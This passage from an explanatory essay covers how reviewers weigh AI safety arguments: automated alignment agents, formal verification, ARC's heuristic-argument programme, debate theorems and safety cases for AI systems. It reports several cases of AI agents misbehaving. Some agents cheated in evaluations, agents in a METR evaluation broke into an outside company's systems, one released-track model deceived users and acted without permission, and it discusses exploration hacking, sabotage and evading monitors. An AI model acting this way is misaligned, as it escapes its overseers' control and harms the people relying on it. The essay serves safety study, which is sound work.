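and then took the geometric mean, which multiplies the results together before taking a root. A method that achieves 80% on two tests and nothing on a third gets zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. An agent therefore couldn't do well by improving on one test and neglecting the others. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

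The best methods achieved 26% of the possible improvement for flattery, 82% for deception and 96% for exploiting badly specified goals, with the other problems falling between 26% and 96%. On all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a further test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for wider testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and usually did well in long conversations in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. Agents that had only one test to improve on did not find methods that generalised.

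Twenty-eight human researchers proposed methods for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea every time. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports 85% for the agents and 20% for the humans. This comparison overstates the agents' advantage, as Chen and colleagues partly acknowledge. The humans had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, whereas each of the agents' winning methods was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Because the scores are noisy, some of the lead gained by picking the highest one is luck.

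Chen and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, this training had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, using about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full safety training, closed 72%.

For a reviewer, this is good evidence that the methods reduce the failures the tests measure. It also changes how a builder should answer a practical objection, because an agent may be able to try a hundred repairs in two days. But the agents needed a score they could improve, and Chen and colleagues contrast their ten problems with ELK, for which no such score exists. The study therefore couldn't test for the human simulator either. Its deception tests pressure a model to say something it knows to be false, and the researchers already know the truth.

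An earlier Anthropic study of automated researchers similarly found that the main difficulty was shifting from having ideas and carrying them out to designing good tests. Its agents also exploited the scoring in ways nobody had anticipated. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, but some agents disguised a forbidden plan or built training data that imitated the tests. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. They warn that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

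They also list rare failures as an unsolved problem. An agent can't reduce a failure that never appears in its tests, even if that failure matters most. Bowkis and colleagues warn about research papers that share an assumption, and their warning applies to test scores too. Ten good scores from tests that all miss the same failure might provide little more evidence than one.

### When a failure story comes true

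Christiano's 2021 story about hacked cameras included an agent that corrupts the benchmarks for the computing cluster it is designing. In June and August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported real agents gaming their tests. In the August case, agents broke into an outside company's systems during an evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them.

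The real agents partly resemble Christiano's. Both interfere with the process that measures their work, or try to, instead of just doing the work. But Christiano's agent also gathers influence in ways that people can't see or understand, and uses it to create a fiction that they believe. People discovered what the real agents had done and could describe it. These cases are evidence of the motive to target the test, but not of the ability to do so without anybody ever finding out.

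A critic could say that the remaining failure stories are now more credible. Suppose a reviewer is evenly split between the view that each story has an 80% chance of coming true and the view that each has a 20% chance. At first, the reviewer should give any one story a 50% chance. After one story comes true, the 80% view is four times as likely as the 20% view, and the chance for the next story rises to 68%.

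This works only if the stories have something in common. Test-gaming is evidence for other stories in which an AI benefits from making its results look better than they are, including the one about faked camera footage. It is much weaker evidence about whether a predictor will think in alien concepts, or whether training prefers a human simulator to a direct translator, because those stories depend on how models represent the world rather than on what they gain from a high score.

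The critic may also have told many stories. If someone describes twenty unrelated failures, each with a 5% chance of happening, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. That one failure proves very little about the other nineteen. The fair way to judge is to write down all the stories in advance, with the conditions under which each failure should appear, and then count the failures that did not appear as well as those that did. A story whose conditions haven't arisen yet should be left out of both counts, but it may still be a reason for caution if the harm would be great enough.

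## Asking for proof: what formal guarantees cover

Tests provide little evidence about situations that nobody has tried, so a reviewer who needs 99.9% confidence may ask for a proof instead. A proof can cover every possible input. But it applies only to a mathematical description of a system, and someone still has to show that the description fits the real system.

### A specification, a model and a verifier

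Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out what a developer would have to supply. Their approach has three parts:

- **A safety specification**, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- **A world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- **A verifier**, which checks that the system meets the specification in the world model and produces a proof or a limit on the probability of failure.

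For the SmartVault, the specification might require the diamond to stay in the room unless its owner removes it. The world model would describe how the vault's machinery and any robbers could move the diamond. The verifier would approve a plan only if, according to the model, the chance of losing the diamond was below some limit, so nobody would have to judge camera footage.

The developer also wouldn't have to prove anything about the neural network that made the plan. Steve Omohundro, one of the co-authors, describes how this would work in a comment on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). The AI can use any computation to make a plan, but it has to supply a proof with each one, and a simple program called a gatekeeper checks the proof before the plan takes effect. A few hundred lines of code can do this check, even if the proof was very hard to find.

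Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. The weakest world model is a black-box simulator, and one of the strongest is formally derived from the laws of physics. They list eleven grades for verifiers, from no guarantee to a proof short enough for people to read. Standard tests and automated red-teaming are in the lower half, and only the top three grades count as strong guarantees.

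The ELK problem returns if the world model is a large network trained on video. To write a specification about the diamond, people must first find how the network represents the diamond, which was supposed to be the reporter's job. Dalrymple and colleagues note the same difficulty with requiring that a chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, since checking this would take a reliable way to extract its beliefs. A world model that people can read avoids the problem, provided it also predicts well.

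Dalrymple and colleagues argue that theory has made other technologies much safer. They report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better understanding of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. However, engineers could also learn from the many bridges that had collapsed.

### Can the model be good enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that its software was free of certain bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing, or even about whether a faulty transistor might stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly 20%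 of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that to prove a new virus is harmless, scientists would have to simulate its effects on a whole human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. He expects AI to help much more with writing proofs than with building the models, and thinks an AI that could build them would arrive too late to be useful for safety.

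Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes a similar complaint in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He tells supporters of the approach that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because they now have to convince him that the world model is accurate. He would rather they ask directly which threats to worry about and why each one would or wouldn't happen.

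Ammann replies that a vague model can still support a valid proof. The model might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, without giving its exact value. If that limit holds, anything proved from it is also true. Engineers call this a sound overapproximation. For a virus, she suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, which requires modelling only a tiny patch of the cell's surface. The check would err on the side of safety by also rejecting some useful gene therapies. Omohundro would have DNA machines refuse any sequence that isn't on an approved list.

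Both suggestions make the proof easier by proving less. With an approved list, the proof guarantees that the machine makes only what is on the list, but biologists still have to decide what belongs there. Ammann's check covers viruses that enter cells through their own proteins, but not harmful DNA that people insert into cells with gene-editing tools, which Dickson had also mentioned.

Dickson also assumes that supporters want to prove a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe answers that the specification can allow for some probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues show how to include errors in the model as well. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a plan that is provably safe for *n* steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

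(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

With *ε* at one in a million, that is 99.9% for a thousand steps but only 37% for a million. Ammann therefore recommends guarantees that cover short periods. A monitor would compare events with the model's predictions and hand control to a simpler backup system if the two diverged, so the proof would only have to show that the backup could still recover.

*ε* is hard to find. Engineers can measure how often a model of a pump or a power line goes wrong, but they have no such records of how people respond to an AI that is trying to manipulate them. Ammann accepts that the approach suits power grids and supply chains better than chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds replied in the comments that supporters call the method feasible only for closed, well-understood domains, but argue for its importance by saying that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. He also called it "vaporware".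 Another commenter thought this unfair because the proposal was less than a year old.

An AI might hide a message in a plan that passes the check. To prevent this, Ammann suggests requiring the AI to also prove that its solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that solution or refuse, which conveys at most one bit of information. But a reader pointed out that the AI might send more by varying how long it takes to answer, so anyone relying on the proof would have to control the timing separately.

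### Arguments that can be revised

ARC has been looking for something between a test and a proof. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu studied heuristic arguments, which ARC described at the time as central to its approach to ELK. Like a proof, a heuristic argument derives a conclusion from how a system is built. But it can be based on the assumption that two things are unrelated, with the estimate changing if someone points out a connection.

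Written with *E* for an average, the assumption about two quantities *X* and *Y* is

*E*[*XY*] = *E*[*X*] × *E*[*Y*].

For the chance that two events both happen, this means multiplying their probabilities.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example with three conditions. A detector reports a catastrophe only when all three are true of a model's output, and each is true one time in a million. If they are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

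10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Finding this by testing the whole system would take about 10¹⁸ trials, but measuring the conditions separately takes only about three million.

Now suppose a critic notices that the first two conditions depend on the same part of the input, so that whenever the first is true, the second is true half the time. The estimate becomes

10⁻⁶ × ½ × 10⁻⁶ = 5 × 10⁻¹³,

which is 500,000 times higher. If it then turns out that the third condition is true in a tenth of the cases where the other two are, the estimate rises again to 5 × 10⁻⁸.

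Nobody could have proved the original figure, because the conditions were never independent. The heuristic argument gave an answer immediately, but it was far too low. A breaker therefore has a well-defined job, which is to find the connections between conditions that the builder has overlooked. For the same reason, a reviewer shouldn't treat 10⁻¹⁸ as a guarantee just because nobody has found such a connection yet.

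Christiano, Neyman and Xu could not say exactly which heuristic arguments to accept. They listed properties that a good estimation method should have, but knew of no method with all of them. One danger is that someone who wants a low estimate could mention only the connections that lower it.

### ARC's current programme

In 2025 ARC gave this work a more concrete goal, the matching sampling principle. People usually estimate a network's average output by running it on random inputs. ARC thinks an algorithm given a suitable explanation of the network's structure could use it to estimate the average at least as well with the same amount of computation. The explanation might be as large as the network and impossible for a person to understand.

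ARC calls such methods mechanistic. Suppose a network's structure suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on the first hundred inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. ARC's algorithm would use 1 for those hundred inputs and an average of 0 for all the others, so its estimate would barely change. If the network always outputs 1, there should be a structural reason, and the algorithm changes its estimate when given that reason.

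The algorithm never assumes that untested cases resemble tested ones, so good test results can't hide a problem elsewhere. This makes it useful against a model that behaves well only during tests.

Researchers have made progress on simple networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes an algorithm that beats sampling on wide networks with random weights by tracking how the distribution of values changes from one layer to the next. Such networks haven't learned anything, so the result doesn't show that the method works on a trained model. The paper also includes a conjecture that reasoning can match any other way of estimating if the algorithm has access to how the network was trained. If that is right, someone could estimate how often one chess program would beat another without having them play.

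ARC has partly moved away from the worst case. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by one of its researchers, explains why. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling programs so that, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell which one a scrambled version came from. If an adversary scrambled a network's weights this way, ARC would have no hope of analyzing them. ARC therefore plans to record the network's structure as it forms during training.

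ARC now wants a method that works on any network whose training it can observe, rather than on any weights a breaker can imagine. It measures accuracy on average over random choices of question and training run, so a breaker can still object that the average may hide a few terrible cases. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped that the extra computation needed for honesty would grow more slowly than the computation needed for the unaligned system, but ARC now considers it acceptable if explaining a network takes as much computation as training it.

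The same researcher acknowledges that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate, and that nobody there can explain how to detect when a model has done well for the wrong reason. The SmartVault's owner would need such a method when the camera shows a diamond because of tampering.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises another problem. The explanation would have to describe any scheming in the model, even scheming that didn't affect training performance, without also describing countless other things that had no effect. Someone who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that its answers to most such questions were now much clearer and bolder, though perhaps no more comforting.

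Christiano returned as ARC's executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says the plan depends on two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he gives less than a 50% chance. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

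### What theorems about debate guarantee

Other researchers have proved theorems about debate, the method that Barnes and Christiano tested with people in place of the AI systems. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras considered tasks that a person could in principle do step by step, but with far too many steps to check. One AI claims to have done the task correctly. The other can challenge the claim, and the debate narrows to a single disputed step that a human judge examines.

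"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proves that an honest debater can win without using much more computation than the task requires, even against a dishonest opponent that uses vastly more. The judge has to answer only a small, fixed number of questions, however long the task is. Earlier theory assumed the honest debater had an unrealistic amount of computation.

The theorem assumes that a suitable step-by-step method exists and that the honest debater can carry it out. It also assumes that the judge is reliable on the steps they are asked to judge. If people's judgments vary, small changes in how they tend to judge must not affect the final answer too much.

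This doesn't deal with obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can locate the false step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed those in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover must then choose one and say whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

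Suppose one of a hundred smaller claims is false and neither AI knows which. The estimator can give each claim a probability of 99%, and the prover can't profit by disputing any particular estimate because it doesn't know where the error is either. The estimator therefore no longer has to find the error to avoid losing.

The guarantee applies only to stable arguments, meaning those where small changes in the probabilities of their claims don't change the conclusion much. An argument that needs a hundred independent claims to all be true is unstable, because it has a 37% chance of succeeding if each claim is 99% likely but a 90% chance if each is 99.9% likely. An honest AI might know something that it can support only with an argument like this, and the guarantee wouldn't cover that case.

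Both theorems are about which strategies can win. They don't show that training will find an honest strategy, or that real judges are as reliable as the theorems require. A reviewer therefore needs separate evidence on both points, which researchers have tried to organise in a safety case based on debate.

### What security proofs leave out

Cryptographers have much more experience with the gap between a theorem and a working system. They begin by defining security precisely. In one standard definition, an attacker chooses two messages, receives an encrypted version of one, and has to guess which it is. The encryption is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time. A typical proof shows that any attacker who could do better could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard.

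In *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, first circulated in 2004, the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued that people read too much into security proofs. Sometimes the proof is wrong. In 1994 Bellare and Rogaway published OAEP, a way of preparing messages for encryption, with a security proof that many people thought covered a strong type of attack. In 2001 Victor Shoup showed that it didn't. Other cryptographers soon proved the most widely used version secure, but with a weaker guarantee.

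A correct proof can also guarantee very little. Suppose a proof shows that anyone who can break a system in *T* steps can solve a hard problem in 2⁶⁰ × *T* steps. If the problem takes 2⁸⁰ steps to solve, the proof guarantees only that breaking the system takes at least 2²⁰ steps, about a million, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

The assumption behind a proof may also be false. SIKE had a proof that it was secure as long as a certain problem was hard. Castryck and Decru showed that the problem was easy, though they found no mistake in the proof.

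Finally, an attacker may do something the definition doesn't mention, such as measuring how long a computer takes to decrypt a message. SSH, which people use to log in to remote computers, had a failure of this kind. In 2002 Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre proved several modified versions secure in a model where each packet of data arrived whole. In 2009 Albrecht, Paterson and Watson described an attack in which the attacker sends a server data a little at a time and observes how much it accepts before reporting an error. This sometimes revealed part of a secret message, and it also worked on one of the versions that had been proved secure.

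In the comments on Christiano's methodology post, a reader asked him why this kind of history didn't make him much more pessimistic about alignment. He wasn't sure, and said he might become more pessimistic if he worked through concrete cases. But in his experience, theorists can usually describe possible attacks on a practical system quite easily, and the systems stay vulnerable because people don't prioritize security. He expected that he could describe such attacks himself for almost any system with a security proof. He also doubted the comparison was close, since alignment is more about not creating an adversary.

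Christiano proposed SSH as a test, and guessed that the researchers who wrote one security model for it already knew of attacks it didn't cover. The 2009 attack gives the pessimist some support, because it was published seven years after the proof. Engineers could change SSH once they knew about the problem, but a developer who relied on a proof about a very capable AI might not get the chance. Christiano said that before any deployment where failure would be catastrophic, he would want proofs of whatever properties could be proved, along with tests on hostile inputs and on models trained under deliberately bad conditions.

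### When the argument itself may be wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) how the chance of a mistake limits what any safety argument can establish. If *A* means that the argument is sound, the probability of a disaster is

*P*(disaster | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(disaster | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

Suppose a developer argues that the risk is one in a million. A reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would be 10% if it were. The total is

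0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. Almost all of this comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. If the developer improved the claimed risk to one in a billion, the total would hardly change. To bring it down to two in a million, the reviewer would have to be 99.999% sure that the argument was sound.

A correct calculation can still give a wrong answer if it rests on a false assumption. In 1954 American physicists expected a bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, because they assumed that one type of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. The lithium contributed much more than they expected, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons.

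A separate argument can help. If it also has a 1% chance of being flawed, and its flaws are independent of those in the original, there is a 0.01% chance that both are flawed, and the total risk falls to about 11 in a million. But if both arguments rely on an assumption that has a 0.5% chance of being false, the risk can't fall below about one in 2,000. Limiting what the system can do may be easier. If limits reduced the risk under a flawed argument from 10% to 0.1%, the total would again be about 11 in a million, even with only one argument.

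The 1% and the 10% are judgments that a developer can reasonably dispute. If a computer has checked the proof, the chance of a logical mistake may be tiny. The reviewer should then spend most of the time on the world model and the specification, because the proof checker can't verify that either is right.

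## Making and reviewing the case for acceptance

A reviewer who has read the objections, the test results and any proofs still has to decide whether to accept one system for one use. In older industries, the developer often sets out the whole argument in a safety case. Operators of petrochemical plants, for example, have to submit one to a regulator (Sujan et al., 2016). In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) worked out how AI developers could do the same.

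### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this system is safe enough for this use". The developer must define the claim's scope by stating which version of the system it covers, who may use the system, for what purpose and for how long. The developer then breaks the claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support directly with evidence, such as a test result, a proof or a survey of experts. The developer connects the levels with arguments for why a piece of evidence supports a claim, or why several smaller claims together establish a larger one.

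Clymer and colleagues divide the arguments into four categories. A developer can argue that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, or that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer might instead defer to credible AI advisers. The SmartVault's owner could use the first argument while the AI is too weak to fake the footage, and the second if a guard checks the pedestal every hour. ELK is mainly about the third, because an honest reporter is useful when the AI can fool people.

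Each objection, or defeater, attacks a particular part of the case. Goodenough's slides *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (2015) distinguish doubts about a claim from doubts about the evidence for it. If the reporter has called the diamond safe after a theft, the claim that the reporter is honest is false. If the staff mislabelled the test cases, the evidence is bad, though the claim may still be true. A defeater can also attack the inference from the evidence to the claim. If the staff tested only easy plans, the results don't support a claim about hard ones, even if the labels are right.

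In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein point out that engineers have no agreed way to say how much confidence a case deserves. They propose listing the reasons to doubt it and gaining confidence as evidence eliminates them. This suits a reviewer who has watched a builder and a breaker work, since the breaker's stories can be added to the list. But a developer who eliminates ten weak doubts has shown very little if the list leaves out a serious one.

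### A small case for the reporter

Suppose the SmartVault's owner wants to rely on the reporter for six months. The top claim is that its answers about the diamond are honest and accurate enough to act on, as long as the plans come from the present AI and contain at most 50 actions. The case depends on three smaller claims, and the reviewer judges how likely each is to be true:

1. The predictor keeps track of the diamond in plans of this kind (95%). As evidence, the developer shows that it correctly forecasts what a later inspection of the pedestal will find.
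2. The reporter is a direct translator on these plans (90%). In tests, staff secretly swapped the diamond for a fake that looked identical on camera, and the reporter said so.
3. The AI and its plans will stay within the stated limits (99%). The software refuses longer plans, and nobody can retrain the model without the owner's approval.

All three are necessary. An honest reporter attached to a confused predictor would repeat the predictor's mistakes, and the tests provide little evidence about a different AI.

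The doubts about the three claims are 5%, 10% and 1%. In the worst case they never overlap, so that at most one claim is false at a time, and the chance that something is wrong is their sum, 16%. The conclusion therefore has at least 84% support, however the claims are related. If they are independent, the figure is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99 ≈ 84.6%.

If the doubts overlap as much as possible, support rises to 90%, the figure for the weakest claim. A reviewer who doesn't know how the claims are related should use 84%.

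The calculation assumes that the three claims are enough to establish the conclusion, and the reviewer may doubt that too. If the reviewer sees a further 3% chance that they are not enough, because the developer overlooked something, the minimum falls to 81%.

Under the earlier thresholds, a 16% chance of failure is low enough for a research grant but too high for a limited trial, where the maximum is 10%. More work on the second claim would help more than work on the third, because halving the doubt about the second would add five points to the chance of success, while even perfect evidence for the third would add only one.

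### Adding a far-fetched defeater

A breaker now points out that the vault contains a magnetic crane, which no test used. Perhaps the predictor represents the diamond differently when the crane is moving, and the reporter, unable to find that representation, reports what a person would conclude from the footage. There is no evidence that this happens. The reviewer gives it a probability of 0.1%, in addition to the existing doubts.

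Under ARC's rules, the proposal would fail unless the builder could show that the story was implausible. In the safety case, the story lowers the minimum support only from 84% to 83.9%, which is too small a change to justify a month's work.

Now suppose years of work have reduced the three original doubts to 0.05% in total, and the owner wants to use the reporter where the limit on failure is 0.1%. The case would pass if not for the crane, which adds 0.1% and brings the total doubt to 0.15%. An unlikely objection can matter more to a strong case than to a weak one, because a weak case has larger problems.

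The developer can respond in several ways:

- **Remove the defeater.** If the owner disconnects the crane, the total doubt returns to 0.05%. The scope then has to exclude the crane, or somebody may plug it back in next year. Showing that the breaker's story contradicts itself would also remove it.
- **Reduce it.** The staff can swap the diamond while the crane is moving. If these tests would expose the failure four times in five and they find nothing, its probability falls from 0.1% to about 0.02%. The total is 0.07%, and the case passes.
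- **Accept it as residual risk.** The defeater stays in the case at 0.1%, so the case fails for this use. It could pass for a less valuable diamond. If a failure would cost 499 times as much as a success would gain, the limit would be 0.2%.

Disconnecting the crane also avoids having to defend the 0.1% estimate. Accepting the risk makes sense only if that estimate is reasonably reliable, and someone with the authority to accept the risk should sign for it.

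### A worked alignment case based on debate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, sketch a much larger case for a realistic system, an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They want to show that the agent won't sabotage the research, for example by inventing results.

The agent works in an offline datacentre. Developers send it a question and let it work for about 12 hours, which might replace one or two weeks of human work. It returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. A second copy of the model answers developers' questions but can't run code, and it would need its own safety case. The developers train the agent through debate.

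The argument has four main claims. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases. The fraction stays small during deployment. And the company can tolerate that many mistakes.

**Has the agent learned to play well?** Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, a model might withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. The developer would need evidence that the model isn't giving up large rewards this way. One idea is to hold one debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to get robust evidence of this, and they call that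 a major gap. They say their reason for treating exploration hacking as the main danger is "mostly a hunch", and they leave the space for evidence empty.

**Does playing well in a debate mean giving correct answers?** Nobody can check most of the agent's answers directly, so the sketch compares debate with an imaginary procedure that examines every possible argument and counterargument. The developer has to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, and then argue that the procedure's answers are mostly true.

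The second step has several defeaters. Researchers often know from experience which project is promising but can't defend that judgment in a chain of deductions. A dishonest debater might define a word differently in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only the last step might not notice. The judges may also share biases. Random errors should cancel out over many debates, but the agent would learn an error that most judges make. The space for evidence that small changes won't alter the answers is empty too.

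The developers argue that the agent will keep behaving as it does now because they continue to train it while it works, with the same rewards as before. This is the simplest of the four arguments, but it fails wherever a few mistakes could do great harm before the next round of training.

**Can the company tolerate the mistakes?** Buhl and colleagues assume that every mistake is as harmful as it could be. They then argue that sabotaging a research project takes more bad actions than the agent can take in one run. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, each with a 0.1% chance of being bad, and sabotage needs ten bad ones. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in nine million.

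Assuming that the agent's errors are independent is generous. An average error rate of 0.1% would also fit an agent that makes no mistakes in 99 runs and 100 in the next. Buhl and colleagues rely on continued training and on resetting the datacentre to prevent the agent from coordinating its errors. But they list as a defeater that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that separate copies might coordinate without communicating because they are the same model.

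As an extra check, the company has the finished paper debated several times by a version of the model trained for checking, and uses the paper only if it passes every time. But a paper that exploits a weakness in the judge could pass every debate.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". Their sketch is still useful because critics can see which parts of the argument to investigate. A result on exploration hacking or on the judges' biases, for example, would change a particular part of the case. They don't specify how probable each claim would need to be, although they would prefer a real case to include probabilities.

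### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published by Anthropic in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues assessed the danger that the company's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might sabotage people's work. They concluded that the risk of the models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* describes this as the first time a model developer had made something like a safety case.

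The standard was that the models should pose no significant risk of this kind. The conclusion gives no number for "very low", so two readers could agree with it even if their estimates of the risk differed by a factor of a hundred. Two Anthropic employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, wrote an internal review, and METR wrote an external one. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes receiving both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR agreed with the conclusion.

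The models were already in use, so a bad review would have embarrassed Anthropic but couldn't have stopped the release. Anthropic described the report as practice for obligations it might have later. Practicing this way is sensible, but it makes the agreement weaker evidence of what would happen if a reviewer objected to a product the company was about to sell.

METR's later reviews contain sharper objections. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little catastrophic risk from automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised the survey evidence, since earlier METR research had struggled to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. METR also thought the argument overlooked the risk from AI greatly speeding up research before automating all of it, so showing that full automation is far away isn't enough. In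 a safety case, both objections would be called defeaters, the first concerning the evidence and the second concerning the step from evidence to conclusion.

METR also noted that Anthropic's claims covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and therefore not Claude Mythos Preview. Stating this limit is useful because a reader might easily assume that a favourable review of one Claude model is evidence about the next.

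The developer still decides which of its systems to write about. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) partly avoids this problem by assessing AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. It includes a statement that, except where METR says otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Every outside review should include such a statement, because readers can't judge an argument without knowing whether its weakest part was removed.

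### OpenAI's guidelines and the shelved model

OpenAI has begun to apply the idea earlier, during training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

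According to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking whether a model recognises that it is being tested, with levels at which training must stop. They also recommend a monitoring system that automatically pauses a run when it detects dangerous behaviour. Staff should keep tamper-proof records of what agents did. The guidelines don't cover deployment.

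Most of the checkers are senior OpenAI staff. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as approvers. The guidelines also ask for written dissents, in which people imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why. Mowshowitz would add the board and ordinary technical staff, so that approval doesn't depend on one level of management. He also wants attempted misbehavior to count as an incident even if something prevented it. He thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement but not a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

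The same week, OpenAI gave up its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons in a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

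OpenAI's own researchers did the checking, and the standard was at least partly a comparison with GPT-6 Astra. The failures appeared in ordinary tests, so no strange counterexample was needed. Such a comparison is easy to apply, but a model can be no worse than an unsafe predecessor and still be unsafe. The rejection was also narrow, since OpenAI still hoped to train later models from the same base. Those models would need a new review, as any repaired proposal does.

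OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company asks whether the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access. Its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. The published requirement would be stronger if it specified when the group and the committee must be involved.

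OpenAI also agreed that month to let four outside groups assess its work: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining four claims about subversion, meaning models secretly working against their developers. They will ask whether training rewarded it, whether strong tests can provoke it, whether models have attempted it inside the company, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

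Apollo's fourth claim affects how much the second and third are worth. If monitors can't detect a model's reasoning about subversion, finding no attempts is weak evidence that there were none. Four favourable answers therefore would not be four independent successes.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the removals limit its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

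By December, OpenAI was proposing that developers jointly agree on capability thresholds and show that their safeguards work before crossing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company had not said where the first threshold should be or what a developer would have to show to pass it. Until someone specifies both, nobody can say whether a developer that followed the procedure perfectly should have been allowed to continue.

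### When the paperwork replaces the safety

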